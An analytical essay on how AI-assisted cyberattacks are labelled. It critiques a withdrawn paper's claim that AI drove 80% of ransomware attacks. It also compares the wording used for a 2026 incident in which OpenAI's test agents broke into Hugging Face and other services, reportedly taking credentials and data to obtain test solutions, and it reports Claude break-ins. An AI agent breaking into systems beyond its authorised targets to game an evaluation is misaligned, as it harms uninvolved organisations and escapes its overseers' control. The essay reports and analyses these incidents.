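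Describing AI-assisted attacks as autonomous can also lead defenders to misspend their budgets. An executive who believes that AI now runs attacks by itself may buy products to fight autonomous attackers and leave weak passwords in place. Kevin Beaumont, the British researcher who criticised Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, argued in October 2025 that real ransomware cases point to password-stealing malware and accounts without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) supports this focus on familiar weaknesses, reporting that AI is making attacks faster and larger without replacing the methods defenders already face.

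Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 analysis from the security company Bitdefender, uses a more careful label. It calls a ransomware attack "hybrid" and separates the parts that show a human at the keyboard from those that an AI agent ran in a loop. "Hybrid" is less exciting than "autonomous", but it makes clear to defenders that they still face a person.

Calling an intrusion just a test can harm its victims, because the people who could stop it let it continue. When a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the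 leaders handling it did not know about the message board. The company blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and resumed its cyber evaluations. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

The staff's reasons for their decision on 27 June are not public, so the word "evaluation" may not have caused it. But moving through a network is normal in a hacking test and alarming almost anywhere else, so staff who regard everything an agent does as part of the test have less reason to intervene. The agents affected Hugging Face and also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

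### How 80% of ransomware attacks became "AI-driven"

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors were in a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for measuring cyber risk.

The paper did not define "AI-driven". It counted every attack by any ransomware group it listed as using AI, whether or not AI had played a part in that attack. Eight such groups were responsible for 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. Under this method, if one LockBit member had once used a chatbot to edit an email, all 815 of the group's attacks that year would have counted as AI-driven.

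The total of 2,811 is also misleading because it covers only ten groups, not all ransomware. It equals the sum of their 2024 attacks in the paper's table. The numerator leaves out two of these groups, Play and Medusa.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
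| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Notice of an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Research on the group's alleged use of AI |
| **Counted as AI-driven** | **2,272** | |
| Play and Medusa | 539 | Not counted |
| **Total** | **2,811** | |

The widely quoted percentage is therefore the share of ten groups' attacks that eight of those groups carried out. The paper's table heading describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. Clop, which Siegel and colleagues call a strong example of AI-powered ransomware, is not among the ten. They also say the 2,811 attacks occurred across 2023 and 2024, but their table lists 5,562 for those two years.

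The evidence that the groups used AI is even weaker than the arithmetic. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. The four groups for which Siegel and colleagues cite these advisories account for 1,707 attacks, or 75% of those counted as AI-driven. FunkSec is the only group whose cited source, judging by its title, is about AI the group was already using, and it accounts for 3% of the attacks counted as AI-driven. For their wider list of 29 attackers that use AI, Siegel and colleagues also cite a Microsoft post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub.

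The wording became stronger within the paper itself. In the body, Siegel and colleagues attribute 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". In the summary, they write that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and that AI is now automating entire attack sequences with minimal human intervention. This confuses assistance with autonomy, and for most of these groups they had not shown even assistance. They also describe the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which followed fixed rules, as AI-powered. They cite Clop's skipping of unimportant files as one sign of AI, but a program can do this with a simple list of file types.

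### The objections and the withdrawal

Beaumont, who monitors the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in October 2025 and said that many of them did not use AI. Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, had tracked some of the groups professionally and agreed. Hutchins objected that the definition amounted to using AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the paper never explained how its authors knew a group used AI at all.

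Hutchins also noted that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023. That objection applies to the paper's examples of AI features but not to its count, because all ten groups in the table have recorded attacks in both 2023 and 2024. Outsiders who track a group cannot rule out that its members used a chatbot on their own machines, so the real share for 2024 is unknown and could be well above zero.

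Gooding raised the question of commercial interest. The paper ends by urging organisations to use AI to manage cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published it. A commercial interest does not make a figure wrong, but readers who saw MIT's name may have assumed independent experts had checked it.

MIT Sloan took the paper down at the end of October. A note in its place said it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The rewritten article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer mentions the paper but still says AI has "transformed" cyberattacks.

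Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. These points are much more modest and defensible than the claim in the title. By mid-2026, security companies were reporting ransomware operations that AI agents had largely run, but a later increase cannot justify a number for 2024.

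The figure had been in the trade press for seven weeks by the time of the withdrawal. On 11 September 2025, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported that 80.83% of the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that attackers were deploying agents instead of relying on manual work. The same day, Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, wrote that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, and Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, also applied the figure to attacks rather than groups. The journalists and bloggers were not solely to blame, because the paper's own title suggested this reading.

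A year later, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a similar figure. Its headline refers to attacks, but the 84% is the share of surveyed victims who had experienced an attack in which criminals exploited AI. A victim of five attacks could belong to that 84% even if AI had played a part in only one of them. In July 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) covered another survey of victims, though its headline makes clear that the figure reflects their opinion. Victims can seldom tell from their own logs whether AI wrote an attacker's code, so surveys like these mostly measure what victims believe. CrowdStrike's 89% rise has a different weakness, since it lacked a starting figure, but all of these numbers look more exact than the evidence behind them.

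### One intrusion in several wordings

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much wording can vary even when the basic facts are not in dispute. OpenAI wrote in the title of its 21 July 2026 announcement that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Only the text identifies OpenAI's models as the cause, and it describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, a word that suggests excessive effort rather than malice.

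Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* named the cause, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* identified the models responsible, the victim and the setting. The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* used "hack" in its title and "accidental cyberattack" in its subtitle.

| Wording | What it implies about intent | What it implies about responsibility |
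|---|---|---|
| "Security incident during model evaluation" | Something went wrong in a test | Nobody in particular, and OpenAI is helping to fix it |
| "Breach" | Nothing definite | Whoever the sentence names as the cause |
| "Escaped their sandbox" | The models wanted to get out | The models, and perhaps whoever built the sandbox |
| "Hack" | Somebody broke in on purpose | The hacker, here the models |
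| "Accidental cyberattack" | A real attack that nobody planned | Whoever was careless |

The word "accidental" fits OpenAI's part in the incident, since the company had not planned an attack on Hugging Face, but the agents broke in deliberately to get the test's solutions. "Hack" describes what the agents did, but could suggest that OpenAI ordered it. Neither word shows who is responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues separately that people trained the models to find weaknesses, aimed them at a hacking benchmark and removed some of the safeguards, and that whoever does this "owns what happens next". Willison (2026) also held the company responsible, writing that OpenAI "confesses" that its own agent harness was behind the intrusion.

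At least one outlet got the story badly wrong. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation* reported that the two companies had been doing joint evaluation work when the incident happened, which wrongly presents the victim as a participant. It also said both companies contained the breach before any significant damage occurred. The words "partner" and "during model evaluation" in the title of OpenAI's announcement make the mistake easy to understand, though the text contradicts it.

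OpenAI changed its own language in August, calling the models' actions "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This language is franker about the models. But OpenAI's staff had chosen the task, reduced the safeguards and restarted the evaluations after the outage, and readers can easily take "no human directed" to mean that no human was responsible. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed, but most of the headlines include only the first.

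### Whether the disclosures were marketing

In its July announcement, OpenAI described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the incident "doubles as an advertisement" for the models.

Anthropic met the same suspicion when it disclosed its first three break-ins at the end of July. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research found it hard not to see the disclosure as marketing as well as a cyber incident. Anthropic had pointed out that Claude never deliberately tried to escape its test environment and that the newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target, which could be read as a reason to buy that model. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, paraphrased the message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got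 3." Another analyst, Esteban Kolsky, thought the real problem was that nobody could tell whether the models were escaping on their own.

Parts of Anthropic's statement fit the marketing explanation poorly. Anthropic said that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities, which would do little to promote the model's abilities. It also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison between models, and its revised explanation in September put more blame on the models. Even if the company benefited from the disclosure, that would not show that it made the disclosure for that reason.

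The suspicion would be easier to address if companies reported the damage separately from claims about the models' abilities, which OpenAI combined in one sentence. Victims and regulators need the facts about damage immediately, but claims about abilities can wait until outsiders have checked them.

### How official documents inherit terms

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses the phrase "AI-leveraged cyberattacks" in its November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity. In the opening summary, GAO defines agentic AI but does not define "AI-leveraged", and it takes both of its examples from industry reporting. Readers therefore have to infer the term's meaning from examples that security companies selected and described for their own purposes.

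GAO's two examples have little in common. In the February 2026 case, an attacker with little skill broke into poorly protected devices. In the June case, attackers used several AI agents to find new techniques and try malicious code against security products. The agents did this "in test environments", and the summary mentions no victim. GAO lists this as a cyberattack, although as described it was preparation for attacks.

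Neither example clearly shows the trend towards multi-stage attacks by agents that GAO mentions just before them. In the February example, a person was using AI tools, and in the June example, the agents worked in a laboratory. A member of Congress who read only the summary might conclude that GAO had documented autonomous attacks on real organisations.

The loose terminology does limited harm to GAO's advice. Its 16 policy options include better sharing of threat information and better use of basic security practices, which make sense under almost any definition. The terminology would cause trouble if Congress asked how many AI-leveraged attacks had hit federal agencies, because two agencies could count correctly and still give very different answers. None of the options' titles mentions a common definition, although GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what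 generative AI can do in attack or defence.

Citing government sources can also give industry claims more authority. Siegel and colleagues cited CISA's advisories, which made it look as though a federal agency had linked the largest ransomware groups to AI.

### The case for loose words

Early warnings have to go out before investigators have settled the facts. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker", which turned out to be another company's test agents. Its users were still better off with an immediate warning than with a perfect label five days later. If companies had to establish intent, autonomy and the model's identity before publishing, many would stay silent for months.

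Strict terms can also help a company play down an event. "Security incident during model evaluation" is accurate, but it is the mildest of the July wordings. Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins on the grounds that they had caused no harm. A journalist who writes "hack" may be less exact about intent, but readers will understand that someone got into a system without permission.

This defence works better for words chosen under uncertainty than for false precision. Hugging Face admitted in its disclosure that it did not know which model the intruder was using, whereas Siegel and colleagues gave a percentage to two decimal places for something they had not defined. Strong words can also be exact, as "break-in" is for the Hugging Face case, whatever anyone intended.

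No study appears to have measured how these wordings affect readers' beliefs or officials' decisions. Gooding cites a survey, sponsored by CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, but the survey cannot show whether headlines caused the concern. The harm to budgets and laws is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test for it fairly simply by giving several groups of readers the same facts under different headlines, then asking them who was responsible and which law they would support.

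### A six-item incident statement

A company could avoid most of these errors by answering six questions whenever it announces an incident: what the AI's role was, what the evidence is, what people did, who had authorised the action, what its effects were, and what is still unknown. The table gives the answers for the Hugging Face intrusion as of two dates. The later answers draw mostly on OpenAI's account of 26 August and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

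| Item | What Hugging Face could have written on 16 July | What the two companies could have written on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | An AI agent system carried out the intrusion. | OpenAI's agents were the source. An internal research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. |
| Evidence | Our own logs | Both companies' logs and the agents' written reasoning. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. |
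| Human part | Unknown | OpenAI staff set a hacking task, reduced the safeguards and resumed evaluations after an earlier security incident. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. |
| Authorisation | None from us | None from Hugging Face. OpenAI had authorised attacks on assigned targets only. |
| Effects | Access to some internal datasets and several credentials | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took limited private data and credentials, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also used a Modal customer's application and four accounts on other services. |
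| Unknown | Which model it was, who ran it and why, and whether the intrusion affected customers' data | Why warnings from May did not reach the people handling the July outage, and how far training contributed to the models' behaviour |

Hugging Face could answer the question about authorisation on the first day, and its answer never changed. The early statement would also have avoided the word "attacker" without delaying the warning. A headline can't fit six items, but it can state the AI's role and the lack of authorisation, as in "OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without permission", which is shorter than the title OpenAI chose.
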